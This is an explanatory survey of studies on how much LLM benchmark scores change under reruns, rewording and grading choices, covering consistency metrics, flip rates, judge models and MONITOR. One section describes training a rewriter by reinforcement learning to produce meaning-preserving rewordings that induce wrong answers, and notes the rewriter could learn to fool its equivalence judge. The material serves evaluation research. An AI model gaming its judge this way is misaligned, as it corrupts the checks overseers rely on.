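A model's answer can vary between runs even with deterministic decoding, because slightly different rounding errors can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. The simplest safeguard is to run the original question several times and count how often the answer changes. If 6% of correct answers become wrong on reruns and 15% become wrong after rewording, only about 9 percentage points are likely to be due to the wording.

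In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) measured this noise when models sample. They asked each multiple-choice question ten times with identical wording and called a model consistent on a question if it gave the same letter at least nine times. The table shows the share of MMLU-Redux questions, from a corrected version of MMLU, on which four of the tested models were consistent.

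| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53% | 25% | 11% |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B-instruct | 96% | 91% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 96% | 94% |

For Llama-3-8B-instruct, the answers to about a fifth of the questions varied noticeably even at a low temperature. Its average accuracy fell only slightly, from 64.5% at temperature 0.3 to 61.6% at temperature 1.0. If the questions were reworded for this model at temperature 0.7, many answers would change even if the wording had no effect.

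The larger models answered much more consistently. Pinhanez and colleagues caution that these models may have been trained on more of the benchmark, which could make their answers look more consistent. The study didn't test temperature zero, so it shows how much noise sampling adds but not how much remains under greedy decoding.

Nalbandyan and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same models. Besides the ten prompts, they ran one fixed prompt five times at temperature 0.7. Their measure, the consistency rate, is the share of all pairs of answers to a question that match, averaged over the questions. Some results on MMLU-Pro were:

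| Model | Ten prompts | Five reruns of one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79.8% | 83.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 47.9% | 54.4% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 46.7% | 47.2% |
| Qwen-2 7B | 49.1% | 92.5% |

For Mistral Nemo, sampling alone produced about as much disagreement as changing the prompt. Qwen-2 7B's answers were very steady across reruns but changed far more when the prompt changed. Subtracting one column from the other would not isolate the effect of wording, because Nalbandyan and colleagues describe sampling only for the reruns, and the prompt figures seem to include the single-letter prompt that lowered every model's accuracy.

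Large variation between reruns can also hide an effect of wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) measures how often judge models give the same judgment when researchers repeat or reword their instructions. On a coherence-rating task, agreement was on average 0.18 lower for reworded instructions than for repeated ones. The measured drop was closer to zero for judges with low agreement on repeats, because their agreement had less room to fall. A small difference between rewording and rerunning is therefore good evidence that rewording has little effect only if the reruns agree well.

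Tests that change something specific in the question also need a control that measures how often harmless edits change the answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that DeepSeek-R1's answer changed 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, the answer changed 14.1% of the time. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the first is not by itself evidence of gender bias. To make such comparisons fair, they had a model write paraphrases that changed about the same share of tokens as the edit under study. A researcher testing misleading text needs both this control and reruns to measure random noise.

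### Grading the answers

Faghih and colleagues used four judge models to sort each answer to the factual questions into "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". They accepted a label only if at least three judges, including both OpenAI models, agreed. Each judge received the same instructions for every wording of a question.

A poor grading method can make a model look more sensitive to wording than it is. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) reports tests of seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Much of the apparent sensitivity came from rigid answer matching and scoring by the probabilities of the answer options. When a judge model graded the answers instead, accuracy varied much less between prompts and the ranking of the models was steadier. These tests varied the prompt template, not the question, but rigid matching can also exaggerate sensitivity when the question changes.

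Judge models are also sensitive to wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested several versions of a judge's instructions that were meant to be equivalent. The verdicts varied more between versions than between the study's human annotators, sometimes enough to reverse the ranking of the models being judged. Keeping the judge's instructions fixed prevents this variation from creating false differences between wordings of a question, but it doesn't show that the chosen instructions are the right ones, so combining verdicts from several versions is safer.

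Requiring the judges to agree can also remove questions from the results. Faghih and colleagues report SimpleQA results for GPT-4.1 on 1,040 of the 1,129 questions, but for the Qwen-3 8B model with step-by-step reasoning on only 813. The judges probably disagreed on the missing questions. If so, the models were scored on somewhat different sets of questions, and the results exclude the answers that were hardest to grade.

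### What do the scores mean?

Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 questions, each in its original wording and four rewordings, and the answers fall into four groups.

| Questions | Original wording | Rewordings answered correctly | Majority of all five answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Right | 4 of 4 | Right |
| 15 | Right | 1 of 4 | Wrong |
| 15 | Wrong | 3 of 4 | Right |
| 10 | Wrong | 0 of 4 | Wrong |

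The same 500 answers give very different scores:

| Measure | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | Questions answered correctly in the original wording | 75% |
| Average accuracy | Correct answers out of all 500 | 75% |
| Majority-vote accuracy | Questions where most of the five answers are correct | 75% |
| Strict accuracy | Questions answered correctly in every wording | 60% |
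| Any-wording accuracy | Questions answered correctly in at least one wording | 90% |
| Mismatch rate | Questions where the original answer and the majority get different labels | 30% |
| Flip rate, by majority vote | Originally correct questions where the majority is wrong | 20% |
| Single-variant error | Originally correct answers that one random rewording overturns | 15% |
| Worst-of-four error | Originally correct answers that at least one of four rewordings overturns | 20% |

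Original accuracy is (60 + 15)/100 = 75%. Average accuracy is also 75%, because the four groups contribute 300, 30, 45 and 0 correct answers out of 500. The majority is right for the first and third groups in the table, which again gives 75%. Someone who saw only these three numbers would conclude that rewording has no effect on the model.

The majority overturns 15 correct original answers and 15 incorrect ones, so the mismatch rate is 30% even though the total number of correct answers stays the same. Faghih and colleagues report many real cases of this kind.

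"Flip rate" can refer to several different measures. Faghih and colleagues compare the original answer with the majority vote, so the flip rate is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong under the vote. In the example, this is 15 of 75, or 20%. The reverse flip rate is the share of originally wrong answers that become correct, which is 15 of 25, or 60%.

Single-variant error is closer to what a user would experience after rewording a question once. Each of the 15 unsteady questions with a correct original answer fails in three of its four rewordings, so choosing one rewording of each at random gives an average of 15 × 3/4 = 11.25 failures, or 11.25/75 = 15%. Worst-of-four error counts a question if any of its rewordings fails, which gives 15/75 = 20%.

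The majority flip rate and the worst-of-four error are equal here but can differ widely. If each of those 15 questions failed in only one rewording out of four, the majority answer would stay correct every time. The majority flip rate would then be 0% and single-variant error 5%, while worst-of-four error would still be 20%. A "20% flip rate" could therefore describe a model that usually fails on fragile questions or one that rarely does.

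Strict accuracy and worst-of-four error contain the same information once original accuracy is known:

Strict accuracy = original accuracy × (1 − worst-of-k error) = 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60

Here k is the number of rewordings.

Any-wording accuracy is harder to interpret. Faghih and colleagues treat it as an estimate of what the model knows, because a lucky guess is unlikely when the answer could be any name or number. That is reasonable for an obscure surname, but less so for a question with few plausible answers, because each wording gives the model another chance to guess correctly.

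Some studies measure how far the score falls relative to the original, which can mislead when rewording improves some answers and worsens others. Ackerman and colleagues criticise one such measure, the performance drop rate, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average score on the rewordings to the original score. If the original answer is wrong and some rewordings succeed, the formula divides by zero, so studies leave the question out. In the worked example, this removes the 15 questions that improved. The other 85 have an average drop of 15 × 0.75/85 ≈ 13%, even though average accuracy is 75% with or without the rewordings.

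They propose a standard statistical measure instead, Cohen's h. With scores between 0 and 1, and divided by π so that it ranges from −1 to 1, it is:

h = (2/π) × [arcsin(√average score on rewordings) − arcsin(√original score)]

Accuracy on an unsteady question falls from 1 to 0.25 if the original answer was correct, so h = −2/3. It rises from 0 to 0.75 if the original answer was wrong, so h = +2/3. Over all 100 questions, the average h is 0, but the average absolute value of h is 0.20. Together, these averages show that overall accuracy didn't change but many individual answers did. When Ackerman and colleagues tested Llama-3 70B on PopQA, the two figures were −0.04 and 0.15.

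### More wordings make a stricter test

Strict accuracy can only stay the same or fall as a researcher adds wordings, because a question counts as correct only if the model answers every wording correctly. Any-wording accuracy can only stay the same or rise, because one correct answer is enough.

In the worked example, choosing rewordings at random from the four gives these averages:

| Wordings used | Strict accuracy | Any-wording accuracy |
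|---|---|---|
| Original only | 75% | 75% |
| Original and one rewording | 63.75% | 86.25% |
| Original and two rewordings | 60% | 90% |
| Original and four rewordings | 60% | 90% |

With one rewording, each of the 15 unsteady questions with a correct original answer has a one in four chance of still counting as correct, so strict accuracy is 60 + 15/4 = 63.75%. The numbers level off after two rewordings only because the example is simple. In a real test, some questions fail only in rare wordings, so the gap would probably keep growing as rewordings are added.

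A strict accuracy of 60% therefore means something very different with two wordings than with ten. The studies described here vary widely in how many wordings they use. Ackerman and colleagues used up to five automatic paraphrases per question on two of their datasets, Wang and colleagues used seven versions of each question template, and Nalbandyan and colleagues used ten prompts. The number also depends on how the rewordings are filtered. When Faghih and colleagues required a second judge, GPT-5.4-mini, to approve the GSM8K rewordings, the average fell from 8.44 per question to 4.37. Even within one test, a model has more chances to fail a question with many surviving rewordings than one with few.

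To compare two studies fairly, a researcher can draw the same number of wordings at random from each and recompute the scores. Average accuracy, single-variant error and the consistency rate are easier to compare, because adding wordings of the same kind makes them more precise without tending to raise or lower them. In the worked example, the consistency rate is 82% when answers are compared only as right or wrong. Every pair of answers matches for the 70 steady questions, and 4 of 10 pairs match for each of the 30 unsteady ones.

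In the MMLU-Pro reruns, Qwen-2 7B had the highest consistency of any model (92.5%) but answered only 44.6% of the questions correctly. Some studies, especially those that compare languages, therefore measure consistency only on questions the model originally answered correctly.

### When "not attempted" counts as a separate label

The mismatch rate also depends on how many labels the grader can use. In the earlier example, suppose that for each of the ten questions the model always gets wrong, it gives a false answer to the original wording and says "I don't know" to all four rewordings. If the only labels are "correct" and "not correct", all of these responses are "not correct" and the mismatch rate stays at 30%. If "not attempted" is added as a third label, the ten questions count as mismatches and the rate rises to 40%, while every accuracy figure stays the same.

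Faghih and colleagues use three labels for factual questions, which has a large effect on their figures. The smallest Qwen-3 model answered essentially none of the SimpleQA questions correctly in any wording, but its mismatch rate was 9.1% because it declined to answer more often after rewording.

GPT-3.5's mismatch rate on SimpleQA was 21.8%. The model answered 9.1% of the questions correctly in the original wording, and the majority vote overturned 41.5% of those answers while correcting 1.6% of the rest. Changes in correctness affected only about 0.415 × 9.1 + 0.016 × 90.9 ≈ 5.2% of the questions. The other 17 points, approximately, came from switches between wrong answers and refusals.

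These switches matter to users because "I don't know" is usually better than a false answer. But the 21.8% figure is about four times the share of questions where rewording changed whether GPT-3.5 was right, so it would be clearer to report the two kinds of change separately.

Similarly, a grader of maths questions can treat all wrong numbers as the same label or each wrong number as a different one. Faghih and colleagues report some of their measures both ways. The consistency rate in *SCORE* compares the answers themselves, so a switch from one wrong letter to another lowers it even though both answers are wrong.

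### Comparing probabilities instead of answers

All of these measures miss changes that are too small to alter the answer. If the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the model still gives it under greedy decoding and the flip rate is zero. Yang and colleagues found that measures that compare probabilities directly detected effects much better than the flip rate did.

MONITOR, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2023, is an earlier measure of this kind. It starts with the probability the model gives to the correct answer when that answer stands in front of the question, as in "French. What language is the official language of Haiti?" Wang and colleagues call this the primary anchor. They then measure how far the probability of the same answer moves in two other situations:

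- The **prompt-framing degree** (PFD) is the average distance from the anchor when the question has a different wording and no hint.
- The **interference-relevance degree** (IRD) is the average distance when a wrong answer stands in front of the question, such as "Irish."

For answers of several tokens, both distances are averages over the tokens. MONITOR combines them across all the facts in the test:

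MONITOR = Σ √(0.33 × PFD² + 0.33 × IRD² + 0.33 × PFD × IRD) / Σ primary anchor

A lower score means a steadier model. The equal weights of 0.33 are a choice that Wang and colleagues say needs more study.

On the question about Haiti, two models answered "French" in all three situations, but with different probabilities:

| Model | With the correct hint | Reworded, no hint | With the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
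| Vicuna-7b | 0.928 | 0.849 | 0.622 |
| BLOOMZ-3b | 0.761 | 0.527 | 0.411 |

For Vicuna-7b, PFD is 0.928 − 0.849 = 0.079 and IRD is 0.928 − 0.622 = 0.306. The formula then gives about 0.22 for this fact, compared with about 0.38 for BLOOMZ-3b. The two models would be equally reliable here by any measure based on right and wrong answers.

Wang and colleagues tested 12 models with 560 million to 30 billion parameters on more than 210,000 prompts about 20 types of fact. Models with lower MONITOR scores tended to have higher average accuracy, with a correlation of −0.85. Computing MONITOR also took less processor time than a full accuracy test, because it doesn't need every combination of wording and misleading hint. On one type of fact, it took 14.4 hours, compared with 42.7 for the full test.

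They also report that when two models are about equally accurate, the one with the lower MONITOR score tends to have steadier accuracy across prompts. On questions about the languages people speak, Vicuna-13b and WizardLM-13b were both between 91% and 94% accurate with the basic prompt. Vicuna-13b had the lower MONITOR score (0.19 against 0.43), and its accuracy had a lower standard deviation (5.8 points against 9.0). The score is less useful for comparing models whose accuracy differs. Vicuna-7b and WizardLM-13b had nearly identical MONITOR scores on these questions, but Vicuna-7b's accuracy varied about three times as much.

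MONITOR has practical limits. It needs the model's output probabilities, so Wang and colleagues could test only models they could download. It confirms that the anchor is correct by exact match, which works for short names but not for whole sentences. It also leaves out any fact that the model can't state under any prompt, even one that puts the answer before the question. Because the anchor comes from a prompt that contains the answer, a high anchor may partly reflect the model's ability to copy from the prompt.

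## What happens when the question is reworded?

Rewording a set of questions usually changes a model's total score by a few points at most, but it changes which questions the model answers correctly. The most detailed evidence comes from Faghih and colleagues, who tested 13 models on SimpleQA, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and MATH-500 with greedy decoding. They tested four models from OpenAI, two Llama models from Meta and seven Qwen models from Alibaba.

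### Small changes in the total, larger ones underneath

On SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, average accuracy over all wordings stayed within 3.9 points of accuracy on the original wording. Most changes on the maths sets were also about 5 points or less, and the largest was a 7.3-point drop for Qwen-3 1.7B on MATH-500. The mismatch rate, which is the share of questions where the original answer and the majority of answers get different labels, was often much higher. It reached 23% when the models answered without long step-by-step reasoning.

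GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the SimpleQA questions correctly in their original wording and 38.4% by majority vote, but its mismatch rate was 13.9%. The majority vote overturned about 45 of the roughly 398 answers that were correct at first and corrected about 46 of the other 642, so overall accuracy barely changed.

On TruthfulQA, the majority vote overturned about 18 of GPT-4.1's 309 correct answers and corrected about 13 of the other 96. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 75.1%, and the mismatch rate was 9.1%.

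The pattern is different on GSM8K, where average accuracy fell for all 13 models, by 3.3 to 6.4 points, but majority-vote accuracy usually fell much less. GPT-4.1 lost 4.3 points on average but only 0.4 by majority vote, so it typically answered an affected question wrongly in a few wordings and correctly in most. Faulty rewordings would produce this pattern, and GSM8K is where the human judges disagreed with the automatic checks most often, on 7.6% of pairs. The five most accurate models all lost similar amounts, 4.3 to 5.6 points, which also suggests a shared cause in the questions. Faulty rewordings probably explain a good part of the drop.

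### How many mismatches are changes between right and wrong?

A mismatch on a factual question can also mean that the model switched between a false answer and a refusal, as GPT-3.5 did. The table separates the two kinds of change for some other models. The "correctness changed" column combines each model's original accuracy with its flip rates in both directions. The last column shows the share of originally correct answers that the majority vote overturned.

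| Model | Question set | Original accuracy | Mismatch rate | Correctness changed | Correct answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA | 38.3% | 13.9% | 8.8% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | SimpleQA | 19.8% | 19.1% | 9.2% | 31.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | SimpleQA | 15.7% | 6.9% | 4.6% | 16.6% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | SimpleQA | 1.1% | 21.8% | 1.1% | 72.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 9.1% | 7.6% | 5.8% |
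| GPT-4o | TruthfulQA | 56.6% | 16.4% | 12.4% | 11.2% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 23.1% | 11.4% | 33.8% |

Qwen-3 1.7B answered only 11 of 1,026 SimpleQA questions correctly. The majority vote overturned 8 of those answers and corrected about 3 others. The mismatch rate was 21.8%, or about 224 questions, so the other 213 or so mismatches were switches between a false answer and a refusal. On TruthfulQA, the same model had a mismatch rate of 23.1%, the highest on either factual set without long step-by-step reasoning, and about half of those mismatches changed whether the answer was correct.

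The headline figure of 23% overstates how often rewording a question changes whether a factual answer is right. For the models in the table, this happens between 1% and 12% of the time.

The mismatch rate can also rank models misleadingly. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1-mini's rate is 6.9%, about half of GPT-4.1's 13.9%, but GPT-4.1-mini almost never refuses, so it has few refusals to switch to or from. The vote overturned a larger share of its correct answers than of GPT-4.1's.

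Rewording also made several models decline to answer more often. GPT-3.5 declined 54.4% of the original SimpleQA questions and 65.1% of the reworded ones. Its correct answers fell from 9.1% to 7.1% of all questions, and its false answers fell from 36.5% to 27.8%. When it did answer, it was right about 20% of the time in both cases.

### Right every time, or right at least once

Faghih and colleagues call the difference between any-wording accuracy and strict accuracy the reliability gap.

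| Model | SimpleQA: original | Strict | Any wording | TruthfulQA: original | Strict | Any wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 25.0% | 49.2% | 76.3% | 58.5% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.7% | 8.4% | 22.5% | 70.6% | 48.9% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 7.6% | 31.0% | 56.6% | 40.2% | 72.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.1% | 2.1% | 14.8% | 52.3% | 29.8% | 69.0% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 4.2% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 65.2% | 44.1% | 75.5% |

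GPT-4.1 kept 25.0 of its original 38.3 points on SimpleQA, so about 35% of its originally correct answers failed under at least one rewording (1 − 25.0/38.3). On TruthfulQA, the share was about 23%. For GPT-3.5, it was 77% on SimpleQA and 43% on TruthfulQA. Faulty rewordings and grading errors probably account for some of these failures.

GPT-4.1 correctly answered at least one reworded version of 20.4% of the SimpleQA questions it had missed in the original wording. The figure for TruthfulQA is 44.8%, but lucky guesses are more likely there because many of its questions have a popular false answer and one obvious alternative.

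The paper gives GPT-4.1's strict accuracy on the GSM8K maths questions as 70.0% in one table and 87.2% in another, so the size of the gap on these questions is unclear.

### Do larger models and step-by-step reasoning help?

Faghih and colleagues ran the six Qwen-3 models, which range from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, with and without long step-by-step reasoning. Larger models were more accurate and more consistent on average across the four question sets, and reasoning improved both accuracy and consistency.

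For factual questions, the benefit of reasoning depended on the question set. On TruthfulQA, reasoning raised Qwen-3 32B's accuracy on the original questions from 65.2% to 81.8% and its strict accuracy from 44.1% to 69.8%. The share of correct answers that became wrong under at least one rewording fell from about 32% to 15%. The comparison isn't exact, because the judges agreed on labels for only 275 questions when the model reasoned, compared with 388 when it didn't.

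On SimpleQA, reasoning hardly helped, probably because it cannot supply an obscure fact the model never learned. The mismatch rate rose for four of the six Qwen-3 models. For the smallest, it rose from 9.1% to 28.4%, higher than any rate without reasoning. That model refused 90% of the original questions without reasoning but only 38% with it, and nearly all of its answers were false.

### Rewordings trained to cause errors

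Faghih and colleagues used ordinary rewordings. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to write rewordings that keep a question's meaning but make another model answer incorrectly. They started from two small Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

The training method is a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The rewriter produces a group of candidate rewordings for each question, each candidate gets a reward, and training makes the candidates that beat the group's average more likely in future. The reward has three parts:

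- **Equivalence** is 1 if DeepSeek-V3, acting as judge, finds that the rewording has the same meaning, and 0 otherwise. A rewording that fails this check gets no reward at all.
- **Diversity** runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how much the rewording differs from the others in its group, in both wording and embedding.
- **Error** is 0 if the answering model gives the right answer to the reworded question, 1 if its answer is only a loose match, such as an abbreviation or a broader category, and 2 if it is wrong.

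Training has two stages:

Stage 1 reward = equivalence + diversity

Stage 2 reward = equivalence + diversity + error, if error is above 0, and otherwise 0

The first stage trains the rewriter to produce varied rewordings that pass the equivalence check. Without this stage, most early attempts would fail the check and score nothing, so the rewriter would have little to learn from. In the second stage, an equivalent and highly original rewording scores up to 4 points if it causes a wrong answer, and nothing if the answering model still answers correctly. Yu and colleagues used about 7,000 SimpleQuestions items that Qwen2.5-3B had answered correctly, and the same model answered the reworded questions during training.

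They then tested the rewriter on questions that each answering model had originally got right. Their Error Rate@1 is the share of those questions where one equivalent rewording causes an incorrect answer. Their Worst-Case Error Rate@5 is the share where at least one of five does. The answering models used deterministic decoding, and the results for the 3B rewriter on TruthfulQA were:

| Answering model | Originally correct questions | Error with one rewording | Error with the worst of five |
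|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 246 | 48.0% | 87.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 323 | 45.5% | 85.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 247 | 55.1% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 391 | 41.7% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 466 | 41.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5 | 645 | 6.2% | 14.6% |

The rewordings also caused wrong answers in models not used in training, though far less often in GPT-5, and on other question sets. Of the SimpleQuestions questions that GPT-5 had originally answered correctly, it got 9.9% wrong after one rewording and 26.0% wrong with the worst of five. On PopQA, the figures were 8.3% and 17.6%, but Yu and colleagues scored PopQA by exact match, so some of those errors may be correct answers in a different form.

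Two of the models appear in both studies, so the effects of trained and ordinary rewordings can be roughly compared. The strict accuracy that Faghih and colleagues report implies that, of the TruthfulQA questions each model had answered correctly, Qwen2.5-7B failed on about 43% and Llama-3.1-8B on 50% under at least one ordinary rewording. Under the worst of five trained rewordings, they failed on 86% and 87%. The difference is large, but the exact ratio means little because the two studies used different samples and graders.

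DeepSeek-V3's failures were concentrated on about half of the questions. If each rewording had failed independently 41.7% of the time, about 93% of questions would have failed at least once in five tries. Only 54.2% did, and on those questions roughly three in four rewordings failed. Almost any rewording of them seems to have been enough to cause a failure, so carefully chosen phrasing may have mattered less for this model than for the smaller ones.

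### How much did the training add?

Training adds less than the comparison with ordinary rewording suggests. Yu and colleagues gave untrained models the same instructions, which already included requests for rewordings that expose a model's weaknesses and suggestions to use double negatives, nested clauses, unusual word order and archaic language. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B answering TruthfulQA questions. The last column divides the error rate by the share of rewordings that passed the equivalence check. It is approximate because Yu and colleagues measured the pass rate on all of TruthfulQA, not just on the questions Qwen2.5-7B got right.

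| Rewriter | Passed the equivalence check | Error with one rewording | Error per accepted rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 64.7% | 30.3% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after stage 1 | 80.4% | 38.7% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after both stages | 87.5% | 45.5% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, untrained | 93.2% | 41.8% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3, untrained | 97.7% | 50.8% | 52% |

Training the rewriter raised the error rate by 15 percentage points, mostly because more of its rewordings passed the check. A rewording that fails the check counts as no error, so a rewriter whose rewordings often fail gets a low error rate. Among rewordings that passed, the error rate rose only from about 47% to 52%. Untrained DeepSeek-V3 overturned more answers than the trained rewriter with one rewording, and nearly as many with the worst of five rewordings (84.5% against 85.8%).

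Training mattered more against Llama-3.1-8B, where the error rate per accepted rewording rose from about 53% to 63%. Still, these rewordings cause far more errors than the ones Faghih and colleagues used, probably mainly because the instructions asked for confusing language. The results are useful for finding weak answers, but they are a poor estimate of how often a user's own phrasing causes an error, because few people would put a nested clause and a double negative into a trivia question.

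### Can the equivalence check be trusted?

The same judge, DeepSeek-V3, rewarded the rewriter during training and determined which rewordings counted as equivalent in the test, which is a serious weakness. A rewriter trained against one judge can learn to change a question's meaning in ways the judge fails to detect. Such questions are also the most likely to produce an answer marked wrong, so training rewards them both for passing as equivalent and for producing that answer.

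Yu and colleagues checked the judge, DeepSeek-V3, against two other models and human annotators. On TruthfulQA, DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87.5% of single rewordings, Kimi-K2 accepted 83.7% and Qwen3-235B accepted 85.8%. Graduate students with a background in language processing also read the rewordings of 100 questions, with at least three annotators per pair, and judged 83.0% of single rewordings equivalent.

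That is 4.5 points below the judge's figure, but a sample of 100 could easily be off by 7 points either way. The difference hardly matters for the small models. Even if all of those extra rejections had caused errors, Qwen2.5-3B's rate would fall only from 48.0% to about 43%.

For GPT-5, faulty rewordings could account for most of the 6.2% error rate if 4.5% of rewordings had changed the question and the judge had missed them. With five rewordings each, about 21% of questions would have at least one faulty rewording, which is more than GPT-5's worst-of-five rate of 14.6%. The true effect is probably smaller, because many faulty rewordings leave the right answer unchanged. But the students read a random sample of rewordings, and faulty ones are probably more common among those that caused errors. Reading GPT-5's 40 or so single-rewording failures on TruthfulQA would show the size of the effect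 much better than reading a larger random sample.

### Multiple-choice exams

Rewording a multiple-choice question lowers the model's scores even when the four answer options stay the same.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question, and the answer options stayed the same. The average model changed its answer at least once across the original and its paraphrases on 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored lower on reworded questions, 5 scored about the same, and 1 scored higher.

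The paper counts a model's accuracy as having dropped if its original score is above the middle half of 1,000 scores from randomly mixed wordings. Each benchmark has thousands of questions, so that range is narrow and even a small drop counts. In the paper's tables, accuracy averages about 58% on the original questions and 54% on the first and last paraphrases. This suggests a typical drop of 4 or 5 points, although the averages may cover slightly different questions.

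Consistency alone was not a reliable measure of quality. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.51). Six models scored at the level of guessing, with almost identical scores on every benchmark, as would happen if they always picked the same option, which would also make them perfectly consistent. Among the larger models, consistency and accuracy rose together (correlation 0.79).

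The paraphrases are a weak point. The researchers had not yet checked them by hand. They argue that the paraphrases keep the original meaning because the number of distinct answers rose with each added version, regardless of order. But that number can never fall when a version is added, and faulty paraphrases would raise it too. The instructions also told GPT-4o mini to complete sentence fragments, which could alter questions in HellaSwag, a test where the options are possible continuations of a text.

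Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found slightly larger drops in a smaller test. It used about 300 questions each from the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. Two models with 7 billion parameters each took turns, one rewording the questions and the other answering them.

| Answering model | ARC set | Original accuracy | Reworded accuracy |
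|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Easy | 90% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Challenge | 89% | 83% |
| Mistral-7B | Easy | 84% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B | Challenge | 75% | 69% |

A drop of 6 points on 300 questions is a net loss of about 18 correct answers. The automatic checks tested whether a rewording was long enough and differed from the original, but not whether it kept the same meaning, and Navarro Carranza found cases where the rewriter had added or lost information. If that happened in 6% of the questions, it could explain the smaller drops entirely. The drops of 6 to 10 points are therefore best read as an upper estimate of how much accuracy these two models lose from rewording alone.

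### Does rewording change which model looks best?

The studies seem to disagree about whether rewording questions changes how models rank. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* found that rankings hardly changed, with a Kendall's tau above 0.9 between the original and reworded rankings on every benchmark. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, report that a single change to the prompts altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases.

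These results are compatible. *Brittlebench* ranks eight models in its main results, and swapping two neighbours in a ranking of that size counts as a change but still leaves Kendall's tau at 0.93. With 34 models, a tau of 0.9 allows 28 pairs to swap places. The 34 models also ranged from 24% to 87% in average accuracy, and a drop of a few points can't reverse differences that large. Romanou and colleagues also counted typos and formatting changes, which can lower accuracy more than paraphrases do. A benchmark in its original wording can therefore separate strong models from weak ones, but it is a poor basis for choosing between two models that are a point apart.

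### Had the models memorised the original questions?

Many benchmarks have been public for years, so their questions and answers may be in models' training data. If so, models should do better on the exact wording they were trained on. Navarro Carranza suggested this as one explanation for the drop on ARC but did not test whether the questions were in the training data.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* looked for signs of memorisation by comparing benchmarks of different ages. Rewording tended to lower the scores of more models on older benchmarks, which had more time to enter training data. But the correlation was weak (−0.33) and, with only six benchmarks, not statistically significant.

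Faghih and colleagues argue that memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because rewording often corrected an answer that was wrong in the original wording. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 gained as many correct answers as it lost. Memorisation should mostly produce losses, so it probably had little effect there. The argument is weaker for GSM8K, where all 13 models did worse on average after rewording. Memorised questions and faulty rewordings would both produce that result, and the accuracy figures alone aren't enough to distinguish them.

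### Which rewordings do the most damage?

Changing the words seems to hurt performance more than changing the sentence structure. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested each change separately on 23 models, with the temperature set to zero. For the lexical version, Llama-3.3-70B replaced words with synonyms. For the syntactic version, a program parsed each sentence and chose a suitable transformation, such as active to passive, and the same Llama model applied it without replacing the content words.

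On MMLU, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.72 points, while changing the sentence structure lowered it by only 1.64. Large models were no more robust than small ones; Qwen3-235B lost 9.4 points from synonyms and Qwen3-4B lost 9.7.

But Kostić and colleagues also replaced words in the answer options. In one of their examples, the question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities", and "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". The original options are names of theories, so a psychology student might also hesitate over the new versions. The rewriter was instructed to keep technical terms but did not do so in this example. Part of the 7.72 points therefore reflects the loss of terms that a person would also need.

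SQuAD, the reading test, offers a fairer comparison because the rewriter had to leave the answer in the passage unchanged. Exact match fell by an average of about 4.2 points with synonyms and 2.7 with new sentence structures. Synonyms still lowered the score more, but the difference was much smaller.

Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrasing questions lowered accuracy only slightly for most models. They used GPT-4o to write lexical, syntactic and unrestricted paraphrases of questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and TruthfulQA. Averaged over the benchmarks, the most harmful kind of paraphrase lowered accuracy by 0.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and by at most 1.2% for six open models from the Qwen and Llama families. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 5.7%, but they ran it with minimal reasoning and only once per question, so some of that drop could be random variation or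 an effect of the reasoning setting.

If Romanou and colleagues left the answer options unchanged, that probably explains part of the contrast with the 7.72-point drop on MMLU. They suggest that paraphrasing with a language model may make a question easier by putting it into more standard language or a style that other models handle well. Most of the studies here used a language model to reword the questions, so they may all underestimate how much people's own wording affects accuracy.

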